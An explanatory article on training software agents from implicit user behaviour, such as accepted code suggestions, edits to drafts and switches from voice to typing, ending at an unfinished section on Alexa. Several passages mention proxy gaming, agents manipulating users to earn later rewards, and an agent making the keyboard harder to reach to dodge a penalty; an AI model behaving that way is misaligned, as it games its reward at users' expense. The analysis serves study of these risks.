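# Reinforcement learning from implicit user signals

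## What implicit feedback is and why agents learn from it

Reinforcement learning from implicit user signals trains software on what its users do, instead of on ratings they give when asked. For example, when a friend texts to ask whether Thursday still works, a phone assistant might draft the reply "Yes, see you at seven." The user may send the draft untouched, change "seven" to "eight" before sending it, ignore it and type her own answer, or put the phone away. She may also sigh, and the microphone may pick that up. She probably won't press a thumbs-down button, even if there is one beside the draft.

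The assistant is an *interface agent*, software that acts between a person and a program by, for example, suggesting, completing, adapting or carrying out steps. The thumbs-down is an *explicit rating*, a judgement the user gives on purpose. Everything else she might do is an *implicit signal*, meaning behaviour or a bodily measurement that the phone records during use and that developers treat as a judgement, although she did not mean it as one. Researchers define the terms slightly differently. Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018), in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, count as implicit whatever a system learns from how people use it, such as the time they spend on an item. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "explicit" for feedback that a person gives consciously, and class facial expressions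 and undirected remarks as implicit. Intention seems the more useful test. A user who types "shorter, please" wants a shorter draft and is not trying to grade the last one, so a system that counts her request as a bad mark is using an implicit signal, even though the request is clearly worded.

The developer wants to know whether the draft helped the user, which is called *satisfaction*, but logs don't record this. The user may have sent the draft because it was right, or because she was boarding a train and it was good enough. She may also have ignored a draft because it was useless, or because it reminded her of the answer she then typed in her own words. The developer therefore chooses a measurable substitute for satisfaction, called a *proxy*, such as the share of drafts that users send.

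### How the agent learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. A rule called the *policy* determines what the agent does in each situation, such as which draft to show, how long to make it, and whether to offer one at all. In practice the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. After each action, the training software computes a *reward*, a single number that might be 1 for a draft the user sent and 0 for a draft she ignored. It then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to a high reward become more likely in similar situations and other actions become less likely. Over many rounds, the average reward should rise.

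No one gives the agent the correct reply. Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to choose which tools a virtual-reality toolbar displays. In *MARLUI*, they name this lack of correct answers as a key difference from supervised learning, where a model learns from examples that people have already labelled. The user reacts only to the draft she sees, so the log has no reactions to other drafts, and the agent must sometimes try an action that does not look best to find out what reward it earns. Researchers call this exploration. On a phone, every exploratory draft goes to a real person who wants to answer a friend, and it may be worse than the draft she would otherwise have seen. Developers can reduce the need for live reactions with a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict the reward an output deserves.

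The simplest version of the problem is a *bandit*, named after the slot machine. Each choice brings its reward immediately, and the training treats it as having no effect on later situations. That is roughly right for a single draft, which the user either sends or doesn't before moving on to a message from someone else about something else. The assumption fails over weeks, because an assistant that puts a draft under every message may teach its user to stop looking at drafts, and one whose drafts always accept invitations will fill the user's calendar and so change which answers suit her next month. Full reinforcement learning handles such cases because it also credits an action with rewards that arrive later. Langerak and colleagues prefer it to bandits for adaptive interfaces because some goals take several steps to reach. Counting later rewards also makes *user manipulation* possible,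 because an agent can earn them by changing the user.

The version of the agent that produced the data also matters. *On-policy data* come from the same version that the update will change. Logs from last year record how people reacted to last year's drafts, and they may be a poor guide to how people will react to a new style of draft. Fresh data are harder to collect when the signal is bodily or behavioural. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, built a reward model that takes a reader's mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze as input. They list as a limitation that each round of training requires showing new answers to people. A reward model that uses only the text can score thousands of new drafts without showing them to anyone.

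### Why developers do not simply ask

Few users rate what an assistant produces. Chang and colleagues, citing an earlier paper, say that 1 to 3 per cent of users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A blog post, tianpan.co's *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* (2026), gives the same range for the share of *interactions* that are rated. If only 3 per cent of users ever rate anything, and they rate only some of what they see, the share of rated interactions is much smaller than 3 per cent. Neither source is a careful survey, so the range is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even on the more generous reading, with two ratings per hundred drafts, someone who receives ten drafts a day leaves one rating every five days, which is far too few for an assistant to learn how she writes to her friends.

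Asking more often, the obvious remedy, has its own drawbacks. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) turned to chat logs in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* partly because direct requests for feedback can disrupt the user. Chang and colleagues cite a 2018 field experiment on recommender systems for the stronger claim that frequent requests can lower satisfaction. This is plausible in the phone case, since a question after every draft adds a step to a feature meant to save steps.

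According to tianpan.co, the people who click feedback buttons also differ systematically from a product's other users, which biases every decision based on their clicks. One person's blog is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the mechanism is plausible, since users who are furious or delighted have more reason to press the button than users who found the draft acceptable. Collecting more ratings from the same people would not help, because a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

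Implicit signals have the opposite strengths. Nearly every draft produces some behaviour, and the user does no extra work to supply it, but each signal is weak. Liu and colleagues call the feedback they extracted from chat logs noisy as a learning signal, and that feedback was in words, which ought to be easier to interpret than nonverbal behaviour. Learning from implicit signals relies on the idea that a large amount of ambiguous evidence can be worth more than a few clear judgements from unusual people. This is most likely to hold where the ambiguity is random and averages out, and it fails where the behaviour misleads in the same direction every time.

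### Where the idea came from

The first interface agents to learn from their users date from the early 1990s. Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok, at the MIT Media Laboratory, built a mail clerk and a calendar manager that watched a person work and memorised what she did in each situation. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) wrote that the work must be repetitive, or there is nothing to learn, and that it must differ between users, or a programmer could write the same rules for everyone. When a new meeting invitation arrived, the agent looked up the handful of most similar past situations, predicted the action that prevailed among the closest of them, and computed its confidence in the prediction. The agent suggested the action if its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, and acted without asking if it was above a higher "do-it" threshold. The user set both thresholds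 for each kind of action, so she could require more confidence for steps that were hard to reverse.

Maes and Kozierok already distinguish ratings from behaviour. A user gave explicit negative feedback by inspecting the list of automated actions and telling the agent not to repeat one. She gave "indirect feedback" by passing over a suggestion and doing something else, even if she only read her mail in a different order from the one the agent had proposed. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes how the calendar agent stored an accepted suggestion in memory exactly as if the user had chosen the action unprompted. This is convenient, but the user might have acted differently if she had not seen the suggestion.

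Maes and Kozierok used "reinforcement learning" in a narrower sense than it has now. When a prediction failed, the agent explained its reasoning, asked whether it had given some person or topic the wrong importance, and adjusted that weight up or down. The evidence was modest. Seven calendar agents worked through several months of invented meetings for a hypothetical research group. They came to predict mostly correctly, and had low confidence in nearly all of their mistakes. Maes and Kozierok expected learning to be slower with real people, who would be less consistent.

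Those thresholds left users to judge when an agent should act. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes LookOut, a program that made this judgement itself. When a person opened an email in Microsoft Outlook, LookOut read it and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then compared the expected benefit of acting if she did with the expected harm if she did not. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked her when it was in a middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment when it was high. The boundaries between these ranges can change with circumstances. An unwanted window is more disruptive when someone is deep in other work, so the agent should then be surer before it acts. A person in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come, so the agent should act at a lower probability.

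LookOut also learned from implicit signals. Its classifier started from about a thousand messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and the program collected more examples by observing the user. If she opened her calendar within a set time of reading a message, the program stored that message as relevant. In its spoken mode, it waited longer for an answer if the user said "hmmm". The costs were defaults or numbers the user entered, and she could inspect them; LookOut did not learn them from her behaviour. An agent trained by reinforcement gets its costs through the reward, and a careless reward can leave them out. If a draft the user sends earns one and a draft she ignores earns zero, offering a draft never scores worse than offering none, so training gives the assistant no reason to stay silent.

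The third root is web search. Thorsten Joachims, at Cornell University, observed that searchers rarely give explicit feedback, but search engines receive millions of queries a day and can record which links people click for each one. His paper *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) examines what can and cannot be inferred from those clicks. It cites data from about 1,400 queries to a Carnegie Mellon University search engine that used three ranking methods, which human judges rated as clearly different in quality. The average position of the clicked links was close to six for all three, because people clicked on the most promising of the results near the top, however good or bad those were.

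So a click is evidence that a result is better than others the searcher saw, not that it is relevant in absolute terms. Suppose a searcher clicks on the first, third and seventh results. If she read from the top, she passed over the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. This is some evidence that the third result was better than the second, and that the seventh was better than all four she skipped. Joachims trained a ranking function on comparisons of this kind, and in a controlled experiment with one group of users it outperformed Google after a couple of hundred training examples. The function learned from a fixed log, so this was not reinforcement learning, but there too behaviour is evidence only relative to what the person was shown. The phone assistant shows only one draft, so unlike the search engine it has no skipped alternatives to use for comparison.

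### From satisfaction to a changed agent

All of these systems, and the later ones, share the same chain of cause and inference. The user's *satisfaction* influences her *behaviour*. The software records some of that behaviour as a *logged event*, and a formula or a reward model converts the event into a *reward*. Training on the reward produces an *updated agent*. People respond to the updated agent with *changed behaviour*, which feeds the next round. Each link can introduce a different kind of error.

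Behaviour is an imperfect sign of satisfaction because other things also affect it, such as haste and screen layout. When Chang and colleagues showed people two answers side by side, readers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer but on the upper middle of the left-hand one. A system that treated attention as a sign of interest would have credited the two positions differently, whatever the answers contained. People also differ in *feedback propensity*, the chance that they show any visible reaction. A patient user who quietly deletes a bad draft may look much the same as a contented user who says nothing.

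A log contains only what its designers set it up to record. If the user copies the draft into another app and sends it from there, the assistant records the draft as ignored. Designers can also use the interface to change the signals they collect. Schnabel and colleagues had 578 people choose a film to watch, and varied how much text appeared beside each poster and whether further details opened on a hover or only on a click. These design changes affected both the quantity and the quality of the signals available for learning, with no change to the learning algorithm.

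Data alone cannot settle how much reward an event should earn, such as whether a draft with one altered word gets full credit or half. Schnabel and colleagues warn that misreading feedback can substantially hurt learning. Metz and colleagues go further, arguing that developers cannot access the true reward and can only estimate it from measurements of human reactions. They add that where quality is a matter of taste, a true reward may not exist. Developers can then check their reward values only against other proxies.

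Training reinforces any behavior that raises the reward. If users send bland drafts slightly more often than apt ones, the agent learns to write bland drafts. Training a coding assistant on acceptance similarly pushes it to suggest whatever programmers will accept. *Proxy gaming* is when an agent exploits how the proxy works, raising the proxy without raising user satisfaction.

The last step in the loop, in which users adapt to the agent, is the easiest to forget. Langerak and colleagues point out that logs from a fixed interface record how people behave before they use an adaptive one, and that people act differently once they start using it. They avoided the problem by training their agent alongside a simulated user that adapted at the same time. Real users of a deployed assistant adapt in ways its log may not show. For example, someone who has found the assistant's drafts reliable for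 a month may stop reading them closely and send more of them. Those sends then enter the next round of training as evidence that the drafts have improved.

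## Acceptance of suggestions as reward

The company behind the code editor Cursor trains a model called Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Each time a programmer types a character or moves her cursor, Tab predicts what she will do next. If Tab's confidence is high enough, the editor displays the prediction as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) explains how the company turns these key presses into a reward and ships retrained versions throughout the day. The company has since also applied real-time reinforcement learning to its coding agent, Composer.

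### A price for interruptions

Cursor's reward gives the model a reason to stay silent by making rejected suggestions costly. The developer first picks a threshold *t*, the chance of acceptance above which a suggestion is worth showing. An accepted suggestion then earns 1 − t, a rejected one earns −t, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

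p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so an agent that maximises the reward will show a suggestion above the threshold and nothing below it.

Jain's example sets t at 0.25, which gives a reward of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection. Suppose a programmer is halfway through a line that closely resembles two others in the same file, and there is a 60 per cent chance that she accepts the obvious ending. The average reward for showing it is 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.35. Now suppose she has just opened an empty file. Even a perfect programmer watching her could not know what she plans to write, and the best available guess has a 10 per cent chance of being accepted. The average reward for showing that guess is 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.9 = −0.15, so it is better to show nothing.

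Over many suggestions, the total reward equals the number accepted minus t times the number shown. The threshold t is therefore the penalty for each interruption, measured in accepted suggestions. At t = 0.25, one acceptance makes up for three rejections. The developer can't determine the right penalty from logs and has to choose it.

This simple version counts a closing bracket as much as a whole function. Cursor's production reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting something there.

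### From key presses to a new model

Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient* method. The formula behind it is

∇θ J(θ) = E [ ∇θ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, and a is the action, which is either showing a particular suggestion or showing nothing. θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the model, and π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with those numbers takes action a in state s. R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state, and J(θ) is the model's average reward. ∇θ is the direction in which to change the numbers so that the quantity after it rises fastest. E is an average over the states that come up and the actions the model takes in them.

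The left-hand side is a direction that raises the average reward. The developers cannot compute it directly, because they don't know how people would react to every possible suggestion. They can compute the right-hand side using only the suggestions people saw, the probabilities the model gave them, and the logged reactions. For each suggestion, the software finds the change to the model's parameters that would make it more probable and multiplies that change by the reward. An acceptance moves the parameters in that direction with weight 0.75, and a rejection moves them the opposite way with weight 0.25. The logarithm gives rare actions a larger push each time they occur, which offsets how seldom they occur.

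The simplest case shows how this produces the threshold. Suppose there is one situation and one possible suggestion, which the model shows with probability q, and a single number controls q through a logistic curve. The formula then reduces to q(1 − q)(p − t). If the model starts by showing the suggestion half the time, the result is 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.09 for the repeated line and 0.25 × (−0.15) ≈ −0.04 for the empty file. The model will show the first suggestion more often because its result is positive, and the second less often because its result is negative. When q is close to zero, so is the expression. A model that has almost stopped making suggestions in some situation will therefore be slow to start again, even if it could now make good ones, because it collects hardly any reactions there.

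The average on the right is over actions taken by the *current* model, so reactions to earlier versions cannot supply it. Cursor therefore needs on-policy data and has to release each new version to users to collect it. Jain says that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Few interface agents have as many users as Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. If traffic were even, each cycle would cover roughly 25 to 33 million requests, although many produce no suggestion.

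The formula also treats the problem as a bandit, since the frequency of each situation does not depend on θ. But an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code. A plausible but badly structured function may make the next hour's work harder, and the formula would not penalize the model for this.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the method with open software. RLinf modified a coding plug-in, Continue, to report a rejection when the user did not press Tab within ten seconds or made some other edit, so a suggestion the user never looked at would count as rejected. RLinf did not have enough users to train on, so it used a large language model to score completions from 0 to 10 instead. After training on about 3,000 Python examples, a small model's average score on the test set rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a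 model in the same series with about twenty times as many parameters. This is decent evidence that the training procedure works when the reward is consistent and always available, but it is no evidence about rewards from people, which are inconsistent and sometimes missing.

### What Cursor gained

According to Jain, the retrained Tab makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If people code as much as before and the 28 per cent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changes (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

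Suppose the old version showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250. (Cursor gives no absolute rates, so these numbers are invented.) The new version would show 790, and users would accept about 253, so rejections would fall from 750 to 537. Programmers would accept about as many suggestions with over 200 fewer interruptions, which is what a reward that penalizes interruptions should produce. The reduction may well be worthwhile, since Jain describes incorrect suggestions as distracting and disruptive to the flow of coding.

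The company reported these figures itself in a post announcing the product. Jain gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and does not report how much of the accepted code users kept or whether they finished work sooner.

### Filtering instead of retraining

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had such a filter early on. *copilot internals*, by a programmer using the name thakkarparth007, describes how it worked, based on taking apart Copilot's editor extension. Before requesting a suggestion from the model, the extension computed a score from eleven features, such as the programming language, whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. If the score was below 15 per cent, the extension sent no request. A closing parenthesis before the cursor had a weight of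 −0.999 and an opening one +0.932, so the odds were about seven times higher after an opening parenthesis, all else equal. This makes sense, since code that ends in a closing parenthesis is more likely to be complete already. Jain's best guess is that the score estimates the chance of acceptance, but the extension does not show what GitHub trained it to predict.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, derive the threshold from the programmer's time instead of simply choosing it. One of them is Eric Horvitz, and the reasoning resembles that of his scheduling program LookOut. Showing a suggestion costs the programmer the time V to check it and the time L she spends waiting for it. If she accepts, she spends time E editing it but avoids the time W of writing the code herself. If a rejection leaves her with the same writing to do as before, showing the suggestion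 saves p(W − E) − V − L on average. That is positive only when

p > (V + L) / (W − E)

Suppose the programmer needs three seconds to check a suggestion, 15 to write the code herself and three to fix an accepted suggestion, and never has to wait for one. The threshold is then 3/(15 − 3), or 25 per cent, the same as in Cursor's example. For a short line that takes two seconds to check and four to write, and needs no fixing, it is 50 per cent. For a long function that takes six seconds to check, 63 to write and three to fix, it is 10 per cent. Using a single threshold for all suggestions therefore means showing too many short ones and too few long ones.

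In practice, Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times. Their best model of checking time explained only 13 per cent of its variation. They instead predicted acceptance, using about 169,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. One model uses only the code and the programmer's recent behaviour, so the system can sometimes skip generating a suggestion. When that model is uncertain, the system generates the suggestion and a second model decides whether to show it. In a replay of old logs, this filter would have hidden 25.3 per cent of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7 per cent. A stricter setting would have hidden 52.9 per cent, of which programmers had rejected 91.3 per cent.

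For the stricter setting, Mozannar and colleagues calculate a new acceptance rate of 45.6 per cent, which they expect to be an overestimate. Calculating the rate from their own inputs gives about 38 per cent. Programmers accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions in the test data. The filter would hide 529 of the 1,000, including 46 of the accepted ones, or about a fifth of them. That leaves 179 acceptances among 471 suggestions. The milder setting would hide a quarter of all suggestions but only 13 of the 225 accepted ones. By the same arithmetic, it raises the acceptance rate from 22.5 to about 28 per cent, a relative gain of 26 per cent.

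A flawless filter that removed 21 per cent of Tab's suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, would raise the acceptance rate by 27 per cent without improving any of the rest. That is close to what Cursor reports for Tab. Real filters make mistakes, so Tab's retraining may have improved some suggestions to make up for good ones it suppressed. The published figures don't show how much of the gain came from better suggestions and how much from withholding bad ones. Jain argues for retraining mainly on design grounds, because it reuses what Tab has already learned about code and teaches the model not to produce bad suggestions in the first place. Unlike a filter, which can only hide suggestions, a policy gradient can also change them, for better or worse.

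### Does acceptance track usefulness?

Both approaches depend on acceptance being a reasonable proxy, and there are several reasons to doubt that it is. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The RealHumanEval* that programmers often accept a suggestion to see it with the editor's code styling, then delete it at once or check it later. Cursor's simple reward gives a suggestion that is accepted and immediately deleted the same 0.75 as code that stays in the program for years. A rejected suggestion may still have given the programmer an idea.

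Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion also depends on what she is doing at the time. For their work on filtering, Mozannar and colleagues used data from 21 programmers who had rewatched their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each suggestion, such as thinking or looking something up. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62 to 84 per cent. An editor's log normally has no such labels, so the reward will sometimes penalise a good suggestion because it came at a bad moment. This penalty might be right if the agent can learn to recognise bad moments, but otherwise it is noise.

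The best-known evidence in favour of acceptance comes from GitHub. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's technical preview and matched 2,047 responses to usage logs. Respondents agreed or disagreed with twelve statements, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". Of all the measures in the logs, acceptance rate correlated best with the average answer, ahead of measures of whether accepted code was still there after 30 seconds or several minutes. But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6 per cent of the variance in their average answers. The survey also measured only how productive people felt, and someone who likes the tool may both accept more of its suggestions and rate it more highly.

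Mozannar, Chen and colleagues measured actual performance. They gave 243 people, mostly computer-science students, 35 minutes of programming tasks, either without assistance or with one of several language models. All of those models are now old, but the comparison between measures is still relevant here. In the autocomplete groups, people accepted 15 per cent of suggestions from GPT-3.5, 9 per cent from the smaller CodeLlama model and 5 per cent from the larger one. But across autocomplete and chat users combined, tasks took 64 seconds less with the larger CodeLlama than with no assistance, and 10 seconds more with the smaller one. A developer who chose between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would therefore have picked the worse one.

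This result is only suggestive, because neither the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models nor the 64-second saving was statistically significant. The evidence from chat users is stronger. They finished tasks about 23 per cent faster with the larger model than with the smaller one (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 39 per cent), although they did not copy code from its answers more often.

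The two studies seem to disagree about persistence, but I think there is little real conflict because they measured different outcomes. Ziegler and colleagues found persistence a worse guide than acceptance. In the RealHumanEval study, accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived longer than those from the smaller CodeLlama, and those two models also saved more time.

 

In the RealHumanEval study, acceptance also correlated with how helpful people rated the assistant, but not with their measured performance. Ziegler and colleagues compared people who all used the same product, while Mozannar and colleagues compared models, which is the comparison a developer needs when deciding between two versions of an agent.

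GitHub has since moved away from acceptance as its main target. thakkarparth007 found that the early Copilot extension already checked whether accepted text was still in the file at intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes, and counted it as present if fewer than half the words had changed. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then concluded that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for how many characters users accept and keep. For its newer completion model, GitHub reports 20 per cent more such characters and a 12 per cent higher acceptance rate. These are company figures again, and retained text is still a proxy, since people also keep code they have not read. None of these studies tests whether training an agent on acceptance makes programmers faster.

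### Learning from edits

Counting the characters a user keeps from a suggestion measures acceptance by degree. A writing assistant can similarly measure how much the user changes a draft. A draft she sends untouched was presumably closer to what she wanted than one she half rewrites.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) gives each draft a cost equal to its edit distance, the smallest number of words or word pieces that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the user's version. An untouched draft has a cost of zero. The agent should minimise the total cost over all drafts, which is equivalent to maximising a reward of minus the cost. Edit distance roughly measures the effort of editing, not the seriousness of the error. Changing "seven" to "eight" in a reply about dinner takes one replacement,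 although the original would have brought a friend to the restaurant at the wrong time, while making the same reply a little warmer might take five.

Gao and colleagues assume that a hidden preference drives a user's edits, that ordinary language can describe it, and that an agent that knew this preference would need the fewest corrections. Their method, CIPHER, finds the most similar past documents and asks a language model to combine the preferences it inferred from them. It adds the result to the instructions for the next draft. If the user then makes more than minor edits, the language model writes a new description of the preference that would best explain them, such as "informal, short, no closing". The model's weights never change, so this is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. But because the inferred preferences are written in ordinary language, the user can read and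 correct them.

Over 200 documents per task, CIPHER reduced the editing needed by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. Methods that inferred one preference for all documents did worse on summaries than no learning, so a wrong inference can be worse than none. But the user in these experiments was GPT-4, following written preferences that the researchers had assigned to each type of document, so the experiments assumed that such preferences exist. In a small check, three people who were also given preferences to apply left 60 per cent of CIPHER's drafts unedited, compared with 77 per cent when the agent had the correct preference from the start. Someone editing her own email may have other reasons for a change, such as adding a fact the agent could not have known or changing her mind.

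*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) makes the weaker assumption that the edited text is, on average, better than the draft. The edited text need not be the best possible or reflect a preference that could be described. Each edit then yields a comparison between two versions. Co-author Thorsten Joachims had earlier inferred comparisons from skipped search results, whereas here the user supplies the alternative by editing.

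How much the agent can learn depends on how far each edit goes. Suppose a draft is worth 4 to the user, the best possible reply is worth 10, and her edited version is worth 7. She has closed half the gap, and Tucker and colleagues call this fraction α. When an edit falls short of the expected fraction, or makes the text worse, they record the shortfall as noise, ξ. They then prove a limit on how far the agent's drafts fall below the best possible ones on average:

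average gap ≤ (average ξ + average ranking loss) / α

The ranking loss measures how badly the learner misjudges which of two versions the user prefers. With a good learner, it shrinks as the data grow. The noise term may not shrink, so systematic errors leave the agent with some error however long it trains. Small edits also hurt, because halving α doubles this remaining error.

The CoRLL algorithm generates several drafts, shows the user the one the current model rates highest, then adjusts the model to make the user's edited version more probable relative to the draft. On three benchmarks, covering film reviews, summaries and assistant conversations, it learned faster than the standard method, in which a person chooses between two texts the model wrote. This held even when the edits were weak or noisy. One likely reason is that an edit can introduce wording the model would rarely have generated.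 The user then does part of the exploration, so the model has less need to show experimental drafts.

An untouched draft is still hard to interpret. CIPHER stores the preference it used as though the user had confirmed it, while CoRLL gets two identical versions and learns nothing from them. If the user sent the draft worth 4 only because she was boarding a train, she closed none of the gap of 6. With α at one half, she should have closed 3 under the theory, so ξ is 3. Dividing ξ by α gives 6, the whole gap, so the theory guarantees no improvement for that draft.

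## Switching, rephrasing and undoing as penalties

An edited draft shows the agent what the user wanted, but many reactions to a bad result don't. If a user says, "Text Maya that I'll be there at seven," and the assistant addresses the message to the mayor, the user may repeat the request more slowly, press cancel, or type the message instead. People seldom make this effort when the assistant has worked, so a developer can treat these reactions as signs of failure that lower the agent's reward.

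### From voice to typing

Jiang, Jeng and He (2013), in *How Do Users Respond to Voice Input Errors?*, studied native English speakers using voice search. The search engine sometimes misrecognised their words, cut them off or replaced their query with a suggested one. People often responded by changing both their words and their pronunciation. After recognition errors, they also switched from voice to typing, which is a change of *modality*, or input channel. Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017), in *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, looked for the same switch in the logs of a commercial assistant.

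Sano and colleagues, who worked at Yahoo Japan, examined 1,000 pairs of successive requests made to an assistant in June 2016. The second request in each pair came within 30 minutes of the first and was similar but not identical. A developer of the assistant listened to the recordings and labelled what, if anything, had gone wrong with each first request. The researchers then sorted the pairs by input method, as Shokouhi, Jones and colleagues (2014) had done for mobile searches in *Mobile Query Reformulations*. Users switched from voice to text in 5.4 per cent of pairs after a speech recognition error and in 1.3 per cent after no error.

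Those two percentages are not quite comparable. Speech recognition can fail only on spoken requests, but nearly a quarter of the error-free pairs began with typing, so they could not contain a switch from voice. The sample sizes that Sano and colleagues give make it possible to recover the counts:

| | Recognition error | No error |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 317 | 387 |
| Began with voice | 317 | 296 |
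| Stayed with voice | 300 | 291 |
| Switched to typing | 17 | 5 |
| Switches as a share of voice requests | 5.4% | 1.7% |

A switch is therefore about 3.2 times as likely after a recognition error as after no error. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update a prior estimate:

odds after the switch = odds before the switch × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant mishears 10 per cent of voice requests and handles the rest correctly. The odds of an error are then 1 to 9 before the switch and about 0.35 to 1 after it, a probability of 26 per cent. If the developer penalised every switch, about three out of four penalties would fall on requests the assistant had handled correctly.

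Staying with voice is even weaker evidence. After a recognition error, 94.6 per cent of users kept talking, compared with 98.3 per cent after no error. Knowing that a user kept talking therefore lowers the probability of an error only from 10 to 9.7 per cent. An agent rewarded whenever the user kept talking would also be rewarded for most of its mistakes.

The ratio is uncertain because it is based on 22 switches. Its approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.2 to 8.5, which would put the probability after a switch between 12 and 49 per cent. The sample also excludes people who typed something very different after being misheard, so the ratio for all voice requests could be higher or lower.

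A weak signal can still be useful across many requests. Suppose the same rates held for all voice requests, and a new version of the assistant misheard 5 per cent of them instead of 10. The share of requests followed by a switch would fall from about 2.06 to 1.87 per cent. A developer would need roughly 90,000 voice requests per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which is feasible for a popular assistant. But a small change in where people use the assistant could hide an effect of this size.

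Users may switch from speaking to typing for many reasons other than a recognition error, such as entering a quiet room or needing to type a password. Sano and colleagues guess that some of the switches after correct responses came from users pasting part of a correct transcript into a new search. Other data could help identify these cases: background noise or a calendar entry for the quiet room, the type of input field for the password, and a paste command for the copied text. The developer would have to record more about the user's surroundings to collect some of this data. A switch is more likely to reflect an error when it comes seconds after a low-confidence transcription, and when the typed words closely match what the user probably said.

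Sano and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the cause of each repeated request. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.51 when the inputs were switches, timing and changes of wording. The score rose to 0.67 when they added data such as the recogniser's confidence and whether the assistant had assigned both requests the same purpose. A voice-to-text switch had the largest positive weight of any input for predicting a recognition error. Switching is therefore informative, but a developer would do better to combine it with other evidence than to attach a fixed penalty to it.

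A fixed penalty may also target the wrong failures. Goetsu and Sakai (2020), in *Different Types of Voice User Interface Failures May Cause Different Degrees of Frustration*, gave 30 people three tasks with a voice-operated calendar. Average frustration was 2.73 out of 5 on the task where people mostly thought the software had misheard them, and 4.40 on a task where they mostly could not tell what was wrong. In the second task, they had to rename an event "Christmas", but Alexa converted the name to December 25. The comparison is imperfect because people rated whole tasks, and the more frustrating task also had about twice as many failures. But if people tolerate mishearing fairly well, a penalty for switching to the keyboard would mainly teach the agent to avoid one of the less annoying errors. An agent might also learn to avoid the penalty by making the keyboard harder to reach.

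### Leaving for another tool, or because the task is done

A user can also leave the assistant for another program. If she asks it when a pharmacy closes and then types the same question into a search engine, she probably did not get a usable answer, though she may just be checking an answer that matters to her. If she opens a map after getting the pharmacy's address, the assistant's answer was useful. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know what she did in the other program. An agent built into the phone's operating system might have this information, but an assistant confined to its own app records only that she left.

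Leaving without opening anything else is harder to interpret. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) list abandonment, which they define as leaving a conversation without completing it, as a sign of dissatisfaction with a conversational assistant, along with interruptions and phrases such as "I said". Abandoning a half-finished booking does suggest dissatisfaction, but a user who asks when a pharmacy closes may leave because she has read "Open until 6 pm" and needs nothing more. A reward that penalised the assistant when she left would favour answers that made her ask a second question.

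A developer can use the assistant's last response to interpret the silence. If the response was "Sorry, I can't find that", the user probably gave up. If it gave a closing time, she probably got what she needed. However, this rule also gives full credit for a wrong closing time if the user believed it.

Counting only repeated requests would miss many of the people who give up. Sano and colleagues found that unsupported actions caused 1.4 per cent of the errors that led to a reformulated request, and they compare this with 14 per cent of all errors in an earlier analysis of another assistant. They attribute the difference to people tending to give up, instead of trying again, when they hear that an action is unsupported.

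### How Alexa learned from rephrased requests

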